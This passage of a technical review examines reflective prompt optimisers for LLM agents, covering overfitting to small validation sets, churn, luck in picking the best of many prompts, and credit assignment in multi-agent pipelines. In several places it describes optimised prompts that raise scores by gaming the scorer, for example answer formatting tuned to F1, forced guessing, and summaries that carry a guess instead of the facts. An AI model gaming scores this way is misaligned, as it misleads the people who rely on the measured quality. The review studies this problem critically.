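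The evidence for the edit limit is weaker. Removing the limit lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks. But on one, a set of maths questions, the paper gives scores of both 61.3% and 56.5% for what appears to be the same default setting, so differences of a few points there could easily be noise.

The validation step accepts any improvement, however small, so a lucky result on one task can be enough for an edit to pass.

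### Results on two reasoning models

Giummarra and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, two open models that write hidden reasoning before they reply. Each optimiser used Claude Opus 4.8 as its reflector, started from a one-line prompt, and had 150 training tasks and up to 100 validation tasks.

The HotpotQA questions came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the needed facts, so the models had nothing to search for. MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems. The test sets had 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 maths problems. These are the test scores, along with those of a prompt written by hand:

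| | Seed | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

The maths scores are percentages of correct answers. The HotpotQA scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer.

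The next table compares each optimiser's test gains with the validation gains it used to choose its final version. GEPA's validation score also gave credit for correct formatting and completed calls, so its validation and test gains are comparable in direction but not exactly in size.

| | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, Qwen, HotpotQA | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek, HotpotQA | +0.8 | −6.2 |
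| GEPA, DeepSeek, HotpotQA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| GEPA, Qwen, HotpotQA | 0 | 0 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek, MATH-500 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| SkillOpt, Qwen, MATH-500 | +6.0 | +3.6 |
| GEPA, DeepSeek, MATH-500 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| GEPA, Qwen, MATH-500 | +5.1 | +7.6 |

Four of the test results remain significant after a correction for eight comparisons: SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA and GEPA's two gains on MATH-500.

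GEPA did not improve HotpotQA results for Giummarra and colleagues, although Agrawal and colleagues reported a 31-point gain with GPT-4.1 mini. Differences in setup may explain this. GEPA's rewritten prompt for Agrawal and colleagues' agent asked for the shortest possible answer, but Giummarra and colleagues' seed prompt already told the model to "reply with the short answer only". Giummarra and colleagues' setup also had no search step to improve. For Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the seed prompt and returned it unchanged.

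Each result comes from a single search, so SkillOpt's 3.2-point loss on HotpotQA may not be typical. In an earlier run of the whole Qwen experiment, SkillOpt produced a different skill for HotpotQA that scored only 0.3 points below the seed.

### Two ways to gain on validation and lose on test

SkillOpt tried 20 sets of edits for DeepSeek on HotpotQA and accepted one. The resulting skill tells the model to include any phrase that the text attaches to a number, as in "X at the 2010 census". Suppose the reference answer is "8,211" and the model replies "8,211 at the 2010 census". Ignoring "the", as the scorer does, only one of its four words matches, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 1. The F1 score is

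2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

instead of 1. If the reference answer is the longer phrase, the short answer scores 0.4 and the new rule helps. Whether the rule is useful depends on which kind of reference answer is more common, and a handful of training questions can easily give the wrong impression.

GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek uses the same census example with the figure 8,211, presumably because both reflectors received the same training question. That prompt lost only 0.6 points, so the rule may not explain all of SkillOpt's loss. Deleting the rule and retesting the skill would show how much the rule contributes. The fault is in how the model words its final answer and is not evidence about its reasoning.

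SkillOpt's 15.6-point validation gain with Qwen probably arose because Qwen was returning many empty answers during the search and the new skill reduced them. The starting skill scored 62.0 on 100 validation questions during the search, whereas the seed prompt scored 82.2 on the test set. Both sets come from the same shuffled data, and the difference is more than five standard errors, so the choice of questions can't account for it. The finished skill also tells the model not to "deliberate at length or output nothing", which suggests that empty answers were the problem. Every call succeeded on the test set, so the skill had far less to repair. If so, the validation gain was real, but only under conditions that no longer held when the test was run.

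### How large a gain luck can produce

Validation gains can also come from luck, because an optimiser tries many candidates and keeps the best. Giummarra and colleagues estimate this effect with a short formula.

A candidate's gain on a validation question is its score minus the seed's score. If these gains have a standard deviation of σ, the average gain over n questions has a standard error of σ/√n.

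Now suppose the optimiser tries k candidates, none of which is really better than the seed. If their average differences follow a normal distribution, the chance that any one of them exceeds t standard errors is very roughly e^(−t²/2). The expected number of candidates above that level is therefore about k × e^(−t²/2), which equals 1 when t = √(2 ln k). The best candidate should land somewhere near that level, so its apparent gain is about

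(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

For GEPA's run with DeepSeek on HotpotQA, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181. The standard error is 0.181 / √100 = 0.0181, or 1.81 points. The second factor is √(2 ln 9) = √(2 × 2.197) = 2.10, and multiplying the two gives 3.8 points. The observed gain was only 1.3 points, so it is very weak evidence that the new prompt was better.

The formula overstates the effect of luck for three reasons. First, it assumes that the candidates are independent, but each one is a rewrite of an earlier one and they tend to succeed on the same questions, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than k. Second, it assumes that every candidate is as good as the seed, but most of GEPA's candidates in this run scored well below it and had little chance of winning by luck. Third, √(2 ln k) is too high when k is small. The best of nine independent normal draws averages 1.49 standard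 errors above the mean, not 2.10. Using 1.49 would give 2.7 points.

Giummarra and colleagues also ran a simulation. They took the observed differences, shifted them to average zero, flipped their signs at random, and recorded the best of k results, 20,000 times. This avoids the normal approximation but still treats the candidates as independent. All figures here are in points:

| DeepSeek run | n | k | Formula | Simulated median | Simulated 95th percentile | Observed validation gain |
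|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

One GEPA run and one SkillOpt run each gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but GEPA's gain is much more meaningful because it fully tested three candidates on 100 problems, while SkillOpt tested 20 on 50 problems. GEPA's gain was the only one of the four above the 95th percentile and the only one that clearly carried over to the test set.

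Luck of this kind explains why a gain disappears, but it can't by itself explain a significant loss. If SkillOpt's edit for HotpotQA had been harmless, the test score would have stayed about the same. It fell by 6.2 points, so the edit was worse than the seed, and luck on the validation set explains only why it was accepted.

### A prompt that asked for the answer alone

GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, while the average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. The prompt includes an instruction that looks harmful, telling the model to reason "step by step internally" and then output only the final answer in a box.

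Unlike the model in the GSM8K case, DeepSeek had its thinking mode on. It reasoned in hidden text first, and the instruction removed only the explanation that would have come afterwards.

The hidden reasoning probably became shorter as well. The paper is inconsistent about whether its DeepSeek token counts include this reasoning, but they almost certainly do, because a boxed answer takes perhaps a dozen tokens, not 727. On 12 of the problems that the model solved only with GEPA's prompt, it had used all 4,096 allowed tokens under the seed prompt without writing a visible answer, so hidden reasoning must have filled them. With GEPA's prompt, it finished within the limit.

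Giummarra and colleagues checked every problem whose result changed. The new prompt gained 18 problems and lost 4. In 12 of the gains, the seed prompt's answer was unfinished. In the other 6, it had the right value in the wrong form, such as "106" instead of "106°". They found no case where the new prompt corrected visibly wrong reasoning. Of the 4 losses, 3 were missing or cut-off answers and 1 was a wrong value.

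The improvement therefore came from finishing more answers and writing them in the expected form. The new prompt also removed the explanation that a user could have checked. Nobody graded the individual steps, so neither the improvement nor the shorter output shows whether the reasoning got better or worse. If the hidden text is available, a reader could grade the steps written under each prompt on the same problems.

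The same instruction would be risky for a model that doesn't reason before replying. Mitra and Mahmud use models with no hidden space for reasoning, so they warn their optimiser that phrases such as "output only the answer" will "DESTROY the reasoning entirely".

Under GEPA's prompt for Qwen, the model may show a derivation but must keep it short, choose one method and not second-guess itself. The reason given in the prompt is that earlier attempts timed out and scored 0. Accuracy on the 139 problems the study classed as difficult rose from 74.1% to 87.1%. Checking less could well cause mistakes on hard problems, but any such harm was smaller than the benefit of finishing, at least on this test.

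Qwen's output also fell, from about 1,220 tokens per problem to about 840. But its total token use rose 63%, from 1,382 to 2,253, because the input, including the prompt, grew from 163 tokens to 1,414. DeepSeek's total probably rose too, since GEPA's prompt for it is several hundred words long and saved fewer than 400 tokens of output.

Unfinished answers may also explain much of Qwen's gain. Giummarra and colleagues attribute it to more correct answers, not more completed calls, because only one call failed under each prompt. But a call can succeed without producing an answer. None of DeepSeek's calls with the seed prompt failed, yet at least 12 returned nothing visible.

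### Tasks gained and tasks lost

The count of 18 problems gained and 4 lost says more than the 5.6-point rise in accuracy. In October 2026, Mitra and Mahmud made such counts for prompts that GPT-5 had rewritten for two older small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. If a new prompt gains R tasks and loses G, then

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

Accuracy depends only on the net change. Churn is the number of tasks whose outcome changed in either direction. These are five of their nine results on held-out test questions:

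| | Gained | Lost | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), GPT-4o mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 of 393 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), GPT-4.1 mini | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 of 393 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 of 49 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 of 42 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 of 38 |

The hearsay task is to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law. On this task, more than a third of the test outcomes changed (17), with one fewer correct answer overall.

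High churn matters to anyone who relied on the tasks that broke, and it makes a net gain less convincing. The 54 changes on MMLU included 31 gains and 23 losses, a net gain of 8. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 31 of the 54 changes would be gains about 17% of the time. Ten gains and no losses would happen by chance only 0.1% of the time. That net gain of 10 is therefore good evidence of a better prompt, while the net gain of 8 on MMLU is not.

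Some churn comes from models giving different answers to the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on IFBench with GPT-4o mini, 1 of 42 outcomes changed. An optimised prompt changed 10, so most of that churn came from the new wording. But any rephrasing can switch borderline answers from wrong to right or right to wrong, so the churn may not reflect anything the optimiser learned. Testing a paraphrase of the seed prompt would show how much churn to expect from wording alone.

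Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain also shrank, from 7.9 points on validation to 5.2 on the test set. Validation scores rose in 12 of these runs, but 3 of those 12 each answered one fewer test question correctly. The optimiser could read the validation questions whose outcomes changed, so its validation set was a less independent check than GEPA's.

### Showing the optimiser what it broke

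From the second round onwards, Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser receives a report listing each question that the previous edit gained or lost, with the old text of every section that changed. However, the optimiser has no rule for rejecting bad edits, so each new prompt becomes the starting point for the next, even if it scores worse. The prompt with the best validation score usually becomes the final prompt.

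The optimiser ran five times with the report and five times without it, using GPT-4o mini on the hearsay task. The report reduced churn on the 25 training questions from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but the net gain was almost the same, at 0.3 questions per round with the report and 0.2 without it. Test-set accuracy fell below the seed's by 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it.

So the report seems to have made the edits less disruptive but no better. Even the reduction in churn may not come from the list of questions, because the optimiser that received the report also received extra instructions. One was to leave alone any wording that the evidence didn't implicate, which could reduce churn by itself.

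The accuracy test was also not very favourable to the report, because all ten runs continued from the same first rewrite, which had lowered validation accuracy from 68% to 44% in the original run. The optimiser had only two more rounds and may have used much of them to recover from that rewrite.

Rejecting harmful edits seems to work better than describing them to the optimiser. Wang and colleagues tested their statistical acceptance rule, which raised final scores, inside SkillOpt. With SkillOpt's usual rule, between 2.5% and 42.8% of already solved tasks later failed. The statistical rule reduced this share in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the difference in results is plausible because rejecting an edit only requires keeping the old text, while an optimiser that is told about a regression still has to find its cause and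 write a better rule.

### The best of 36 prompts

Luck can inflate the final test score when researchers test many finished prompts and report the best, even if every optimiser chose its prompt on separate validation data. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this effect on CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic online comments.

Of their 36 prompts, 25 came from optimisers such as GEPA and ProTeGi, and 11 were one-line edits that made the seed prompt more or less strict. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones. They calculated it separately for comments mentioning each of eight identity groups and used the lowest of the eight results.

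The best prompt beat the seed by 1.9 points. To estimate how large the best gain could be by luck alone, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test comments 4,000 times. Each time, they calculated every prompt's gain over the seed, subtracted its gain on the real test set, and recorded the largest result. The subtraction removes any real advantage and leaves the noise. Because all 36 prompts are scored on the same resampled comments, the method also accounts for similarities between prompts, which the √(2 ln k) formula ignores.

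The observed gain of 1.9 points was smaller than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 prompts would gain on average by luck if none were better than the seed. The gain from luck was at least 1.9 points in 74% of the resamples, with or without the one-line edits.

Most of the prompts made the model noticeably more or less likely to call a comment toxic, which raised accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other. As with the hearsay task, many answers changed but the overall score hardly moved.

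The same method can also confirm a gain. On MultiNLI, where the task was to say whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gain of 1.4 points on average, and it produced a gain of at least 3.8 in only 1.4% of resamples. But that gain depended on the model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts across MultiNLI and a multilingual toxicity benchmark that, with Gemma 3 12B, significantly helped the group with the lowest seed score. None of the four significantly helped that group with GPT-4o mini or Qwen3 235B, and two did significant harm with at least one of those models.

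### Fixed prompts with only 30 training problems

The largest reported loss from reflective optimisation in these experiments comes from a small dataset. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, gave several optimisers 30 difficult arithmetic problems and tested their prompts on 50 others, using GPT-4o mini. MAGE is Singh's own extension of GEPA, which adds a memory of earlier prompts, an adaptive judge, and selection for brevity and safety as well as accuracy. These are averages over five runs:

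| Prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain seed prompt | 62.4% |
| General request to think step by step | 68.0% |
| Structured maths prompt | 70.0% |
| GEPA | 34.0% |
| MAGE | 46.4% |

Every fixed prompt beat both reflective optimisers. Singh attributes GEPA's result to overfitting, because several similar failures among 30 problems can dominate the reflector's input and push the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

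The paper's figures do not fit the overfitting explanation well. An overfitted prompt should do well on its training problems, but in the one run with reported training scores, GEPA's training score rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is close to its test score. The paper also gives two accuracies for the seed prompt on this model, 62.4% in the main results and about 33% in a later discussion. If 33% is the right comparison, GEPA made almost no difference. Singh may have run or scored the fixed prompts differently from the optimised ones, and used his own reimplementation of GEPA. On a second benchmark, of logic puzzles, GEPA scored 79.2%, the same as the seed prompt.

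Trying a few fixed prompts first is sensible anyway, since it needs no training data and costs little. But this experiment is weak evidence that fixed prompts generally beat reflective optimisers, even on small datasets. In Giummarra and colleagues' maths experiment, which used 150 problems for training and 100 for validation, GEPA beat the hand-written prompt by 3.6 points on both models.

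## Systems of several agents judged by one final score

Most of the optimised prompts that did worse on new questions belonged to a single model call, so it was clear which prompt was at fault. When an agent has several modules, a wrong final answer could come from any of them, or from how two of them work together. Finding the cause is called the credit assignment problem.

### Which prompt to change

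GEPA updates the modules in turn, so the reflector must rewrite the prompt of whichever module is next, even if the fault lies elsewhere. If the search module missed a document but the answering module is next, the reflector can only change the answering prompt to work without that document, perhaps by telling the module to guess. Agrawal and colleagues were able to use a list of missing documents to guide the rewriting of the second-hop prompt, but few tasks provide such a list.

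A rewritten prompt can also work well with the next module's current prompt while making its own module's output worse. In a hypothetical example, one module summarises documents and another answers from the summary. The old answering prompt makes the model repeat whatever the summary concludes, so a new summarising prompt can succeed by including a guess at the answer and leaving out most of the facts. A new answering prompt would combine the facts properly, but most of them are no longer in the summary.

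| | Old answering prompt | New answering prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old summaries, with the facts | 60% | 72% |
| New summaries, with a guess | 66% | 64% |

An optimiser that tries the new summaries first will keep them, because they raise the score from 60% to 66%. It will then reject the new answering prompt, because that would lower the score to 64%. It never reaches 72%, and its summaries end up worse than they were at the start, even though its score is higher.

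The new summaries raise the final score by 6 points with one answering prompt and lower it by 8 with the other. When the effect of changing one prompt depends on another prompt, the two are said to interact. Without interactions, an optimiser could safely improve each prompt separately.

Several methods try to find the responsible module before rewriting anything. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) has a model pick one cause for each agent's failure from a fixed list, such as missing knowledge or a misread question. In *CANTANTE* (2026), a model compares several runs of the same question under different prompts and gives each agent a credit between −1 and +1.

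*AgentGrad* (2026) uses a more direct test. It takes a failed run and adds a hint to one agent's prompt, starting with the last agent, then reruns that agent and any that follow. If the final answer is now right, AgentGrad chooses that agent's prompt to revise. Correcting that agent is enough to fix the answer, but a different agent may have made the mistake. For example, if the search agent misses a document and a hint lets the answering agent succeed without it, the search prompt stays unchanged.

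*CEPO* (2026) instructs its optimiser to judge each agent only by that agent's own input and output, and to ignore later corrections. This prevents a bad summary from being judged good just because the next agent corrected it. The drawback is that the optimiser doesn't see what the next agent needed.

### Gains and losses across team designs

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) measured how well GEPA works on teams of agents. Its version of GEPA keeps a separate pool of prompts for each agent and rewrites one agent's prompt at a time. The reflector receives that agent's trace, its exchanges with the others, the team's final result and the evaluator's feedback. The agents ran on Qwen3.5 9B with thinking switched off, and the reflector was a much larger Qwen model.

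The nine tasks cover reasoning, coding and tool calling. Bai and Shi tried each with a single agent and with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work in parallel and take a majority vote.
- Sequential agents each pass their output to the next.
- A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out subtasks and assembles the results.
- Decentralised agents all exchange messages once, then vote or, for code, submit the program that passes the most tests.

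These are the changes in test score, in points, when all the teams used the same software framework:

| | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +4.2 | +14.0 (APPS, coding) | −3.3 (SWE-bench, software repair) |
| Independent | −0.5 | +6.0 (ToolHop, tool use) | −16.0 (MATH) |
| Sequential | +0.5 | +9.0 (API-Bank, tool use) | −6.6 (SWE-bench) |
| Centralised | +1.6 | +14.0 (APPS) | −9.0 (HotpotQA) |
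| Decentralised | +2.3 | +12.0 (HotpotQA) | none |

Of the 36 team results, 16 were gains, 12 showed no change and 8 were losses. Bai and Shi kept the seed prompts unless the new ones scored higher on validation, so all eight losing sets of prompts had beaten their seeds on the validation tasks, which is not surprising with only 25 of them.

The headline gain of 24 points comes from a separate experiment with several existing frameworks, in which a sequential team built in CrewAI rose from 60% to 84% on BFCL, a test of function calling. But the sequential team in the common framework, LangGraph, already scored 84% with its seed prompts, and optimisation lowered that to 80%. The next largest gain was from 62% to 80% on APPS, where the LangGraph team started at 82%. In both cases, optimisation seems to have corrected a weak starting point.

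The headline loss, from 76% to 60% on MATH, is about two and a half standard errors if the test had 100 problems, as the scores suggest. It is also the worst of several dozen results, so luck may have exaggerated it. Independent agents never exchange messages, so a bad handoff can't explain it. Each agent may have got worse, or their mistakes may have become more alike, which weakens a majority vote. Scoring each agent separately would distinguish these explanations.

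Bai and Shi found that coding and tool-calling tasks gained more than reasoning tasks. They suggest that instructions work best when an agent's own behaviour is explicit and easy to check, as with a function's name and arguments. This is plausible, but the average score fell for software repair, which can also be checked by running tests.

They also found that average gains on HotpotQA and a coding benchmark rose from 1.6 points when agents exchanged free text to 4.3 when they used a strict message template. But the teams with the template started lower, at 17.9% against 21.1%, and still finished slightly lower, at 22.1% against 22.8%. GEPA therefore mostly recovered the points lost by using the template. A version of MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2, did better with the template, reaching 24.1% against 21.3% with free text.

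Gains shrank as teams grew, from 2.4 points with two agents to a loss of 2.1 with ten. The centralised team on HotpotQA contributed heavily to this, falling from 17% to 5% with ten agents. Some of these figures may be unstable. In the experiment on message formats, the centralised team with free text gained 1 point on HotpotQA instead of losing 9, and the decentralised team lost 2 instead of gaining 12. The settings may have differed, but the decentralised team's seed prompts scored 29% in one experiment and 20% in the other, so much of its 12-point gain could be noise.

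### What changed inside the agents

Bai and Shi scored only final outputs, but they also print some of the prompts, including some for a centralised team that repairs software. The manager's original prompt listed three tools for reading code and three for delegating work to a navigator, a patcher and a tester. The optimised prompt omits all three delegation tools and adds tools for writing files and running commands. It instructs the manager to "Rely strictly on the 5 tools listed above", but elsewhere still instructs it to delegate.

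The workers' prompts changed too. The navigator's prompt no longer includes the instruction not to edit files, and it now lists a tool for writing them. The patcher now has a tool that overwrites whole files instead of one that replaces a single exact passage.

If the real tools stayed the same, as the paper says they did, these prompts describe tools that some agents didn't have. The team's score still rose from 30.0% to 33.3%, probably one more solved task out of 30, so this would be a good example of a worse intermediate step behind a slightly better score. But all four optimised prompts list the same five tools, and a reflector that rewrites one agent at a time is unlikely to invent the same list four times. Perhaps the optimised prompts started from an earlier version of the team, in which every agent had those five tools. Counting the failed tool calls in the traces would show whether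 some agents really lacked them.

The HotpotQA prompt for independent agents requires a search and a full page read for each step of the question, and a check that the page is about the right person or place. These are sensible research instructions, but the score went from 27% to 26%. The prompt also asks for full official names, such as "Cincinnati metropolitan area" instead of "Cincinnati", and HotpotQA's exact-match scorer rejects the longer name if the reference answer is the short one. The research may have improved while the answers became harder to match, so a flat final score can hide better steps as well as worse ones.

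*Simplicity is Enough* gives a clearer account of damage inside an agent. It tested GEPA and its own optimiser, ReAPO, on five business tasks. In one task, an agent sends each customer request to one of five specialist agents. GEPA's candidate prompts left out escalation to a human, sent returns to the agent for disputes, or bypassed delegation entirely. This worse routing lowered every candidate's final score on full validation, so GEPA rejected them all and returned the original prompt.

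On another of these tasks, answering questions about products, GEPA's prompt lowered the test score from 83.7% to 73.3%. Many runs had failed to end with the required tool call, so their answers received no score. When the researchers forced every run to submit an answer, GEPA's prompt scored 85.2% and the original 84.4%, which suggests that the drop came from the missing tool calls rather than from worse answers.

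### Testing whether prompts interact

The invented summariser's and answerer's prompts interact strongly, but real prompts may not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested whether they do in two-agent pipelines, where agent A's response goes to agent B. They wrote ten varied prompts for each agent and ran all 100 combinations on 30 questions. Repeating this for three tasks (HotpotQA, short Python programs and news summaries) and two models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite) gave 18,000 evaluations in total.

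They then split the variation in scores into parts, using a standard method called analysis of variance:

score = average + question + A's prompt + B's prompt + interaction + noise

The question term reflects how hard each question is. The interaction term is whatever a particular pair of prompts adds beyond the separate effects of the two. Even with no real interaction, noise makes this term larger than zero, so the test compares the two. With ten prompts each, the interaction has 9 × 9 = 81 degrees of freedom, and the noise has 99 × 29 = 2,871. For Haiku on the programming task, interaction accounted for 2.15% of the variation and noise for 77.4%, so

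F = (2.15 / 81) / (77.4 / 2,871) = 0.98

Noise alone would produce an F near 1, and F was below 1 for all six combinations of model and task. Question difficulty explained between 19% and 91% of the variation, while each agent's prompt explained less than 1%. The best pair of prompts scored at most 3.3 points higher than the pair chosen separately.

This is good evidence that ordinary differences in wording rarely interact in a simple pipeline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them insensitive to how their input is phrased. But they wrote the two sets of prompts independently. A reflector that reads traces of both agents could write a prompt for one that relies on the other's habits, as with the summary that contained a guess. This test would not include such prompts. Zhang and colleagues also expect more interaction in pipelines with three or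 more agents, feedback loops, shared memory or structured messages, and many real agents have several of these features.

If the prompts didn't interact, credit assignment would be easier, because an optimiser could change one prompt at a time and trust that the change in score would persist when it changed the others. This wouldn't protect intermediate steps, though, since the score could still rise because a module had learned to guess.

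### Testing whether a prompt is worth optimising

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested single agents. They ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks, for a total of 72 runs on Claude Haiku. Each optimiser had 20 training questions and tried about 100 prompts. On 100 test questions, 49% of the runs scored below the unoptimised prompt, which is the coin flip in the paper's title. The optimisers included OPRO, evolutionary methods and APE, a simple method that generates prompts and keeps the best. GEPA was not tested.

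The 49% combines two different results. On HelpSteer2, which asks the model to grade responses, all six optimisers improved the average score, by between 1.3 and 6.8 points. Haiku could write the JSON grades that the task required, but by default it wrote prose. On the other three tasks, 12 of the 18 average scores were below the unoptimised prompt's. These losses were small, averaging between 0.2 and 0.8 points per task, so "no effect" describes the results on most tasks better than a coin flip between success and failure.

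The results also depended on the model. Only one of the six optimisers helped Nova Lite on HelpSteer2, but four helped it on Feedback-Bench, where only one had helped Haiku.

Zhang and colleagues blame overfitting and noisy scores from only 20 questions. The iterative optimisers scored up to 5.6 points higher on training questions than on test questions, while APE, which doesn't build on earlier prompts, showed no such gap.

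They recommend two checks before optimising. The first is to run the 10 × 10 grid of prompts, which costs about $80, and optimise the agents separately if F is below 1. The second is to write 10 to 20 candidate prompts for the agent that matters most and test them on 20 new questions, which takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. They recommend optimising only if the best candidate beats the original prompt by more than 2 points.

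Both checks are good ideas with poor thresholds. If there is no interaction, F still comes out above 1 about half the time, so a cutoff near 1.3 would be more sensible for a grid of this size. A prompt can pass the 2-point rule by luck, as with other small validation sets. Suppose the difference between a candidate and the original has a standard deviation of 10 points from question to question. Over 20 questions, the average difference has a standard error of 10 / √20 = 2.2 points. The best of ten prompts that are only as good as the original would appear about 3.4 points better and would usually pass. Retesting the winner on fresh questions would fix this with little extra work.

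### A separate reward for each module

Another remedy is to give each module a score of its own. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, trained a small language model to predict how much each module's output would help the whole system. They collected training data for a module in three steps:

1. Run the system up to that module and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the system several times from each output and average the final scores.
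3. Label the output with the higher average as the better one.

The reward model r then learns to score the better output, y⁺, above the worse one, y⁻, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the module's input and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Optimas improves one module at a time using this local reward. It keeps a change only if the final score also rises on a small validation set, and then updates the reward models to match the changed system.

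Optimas improved all five systems that Wu and colleagues tested. On HotpotQA, it raised the score from 33.8 to 50.5, while DSPy's optimiser raised it to 44.9 and TextGrad lowered it to 24.9. They did not compare Optimas with GEPA. Optimas could also choose models, train weights or change settings such as the number of documents to retrieve, so better prompts explain only part of these gains. The code-writing system was the only one in which it changed prompts alone, and the score there rose from 36.7% to 38.9%.

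Wu and colleagues tested whether local and final rewards agreed by checking how often, in a pair of outputs, the one with the higher local reward also led to the higher final score. It did so 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, picked the better output 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o is an old model and the outputs in a pair may have been very similar, but the result suggests a problem for reflective optimisers: a language model may explain convincingly which step went wrong without being able to tell which output would have helped.

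However, the local reward was trained on final scores, so the 78% measures only how well it predicts them, not whether good steps and good final scores go together. The local reward can also reproduce the final scorer's faults. On HotpotQA, it gave short outputs higher scores because the final scorer does, and Optimas then produced a prompt that limited the answer's length. In the invented example, a local reward trained alongside the old answering prompt would give higher scores to the summaries with a guess. Optimas could also stop improving at 66%, because its convergence proof guarantees only that no change to a single module would help.

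*PRO-Step* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that train a search model's weights by rewarding each step for the final score. Such rewards do not penalise bad retrieval that happens to lead to the right answer. PRO-Step instead uses a model to judge whether each step is logical and supported by evidence. It beat Search-R1, which learns only from final results, by an average of 3.4 F1 points.

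### Reading the steps before changing the prompt

FAPO optimises the final score but examines every step before changing anything. It uses the coding agent Claude Code, which groups failures by the step where they began and decides whether a prompt edit could fix them. A second agent reviews each proposed change. If prompt edits stop helping and the evidence suggests the system's design is the problem, FAPO may change the design too.

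Kassianik and colleagues report that FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, with an average lead of 14.1 points across all 18. In six of them, FAPO changed the system's design, and its average lead was 33.8 points. For example, it added rounds of search on HoVer and code that enforces the required format on IFBench, neither of which GEPA could do. In the other 12, FAPO changed only prompts. It won nine of these, and its average lead across the 12 was about 4.3 points.

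By inspecting the agent's steps on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, FAPO found 13 answers that were right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A rule to be brief raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule to always answer raised it to 70.3%. FAPO attributed most of the remaining failures to retrieval, which prompt edits were unlikely to fix. Both rules changed only how the agent answered, so they raised the score without improving retrieval. The second rule probably made the agent guess in cases where it had previously refused to answer for lack of evidence.

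ReAPO takes a similar but simpler approach. One language model runs the agent, reads up to 15 of the worst traces, identifies the prompt behind each failure and revises it. Its instructions require each prompt to suit the module that will use the output, not only the final answer. For example, a summary that feeds a search module should keep the names and connecting facts needed for the next search instead of extracting the answer.

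This rule addresses the fault in the invented example, as long as the reflector writes for what the next module needs rather than how that module currently behaves. In *Simplicity is Enough*, removing the rule along with other guidance lowered scores on almost every benchmark, with the largest drop, 7.4 points, on HoVer. But the shorter instructions also limited the optimiser to 5 failures instead of 15, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the rule.

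With GPT-4.1 mini as both agent and optimiser, ReAPO roughly matched GEPA on five of six public benchmarks and did worse on the sixth, PUPA. It used 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts and cost $17 in total, against $65 for GEPA. Its main weakness is that it keeps only one sequence of prompts, each revised from the last, so an early mistake can persist. On a task about insurance claims, an early rule to return the answer as plain text prevented some runs from finishing, and every later prompt kept that rule.

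### Direct measurements of intermediate steps

No study seems to have scored an agent's searches, plans or reasoning separately from its final output, both before and after a reflective optimiser rewrote its prompts.

The closest evidence again comes from HoVer, because its final score measures retrieval. In *Simplicity is Enough*, GEPA raised this score from 36.9% to 57.3% with Qwen3.5 9B, and from 45.4% to 58.5% with a larger Qwen model. ReAPO's results were similar. These are averages over five test runs, and the gains are far larger than the uncertainty. But these results don't show how searching changes when only the final answer is scored.

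PUPA, the task of getting an outside model's help without revealing personal details, shows how the choice of score can matter. The paper separates the score into the privacy of the outgoing request, which is an intermediate step, and the quality of the final answer:

| Prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini | Privacy of the request | Quality of the answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 93.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
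| ReAPO | 88.9% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

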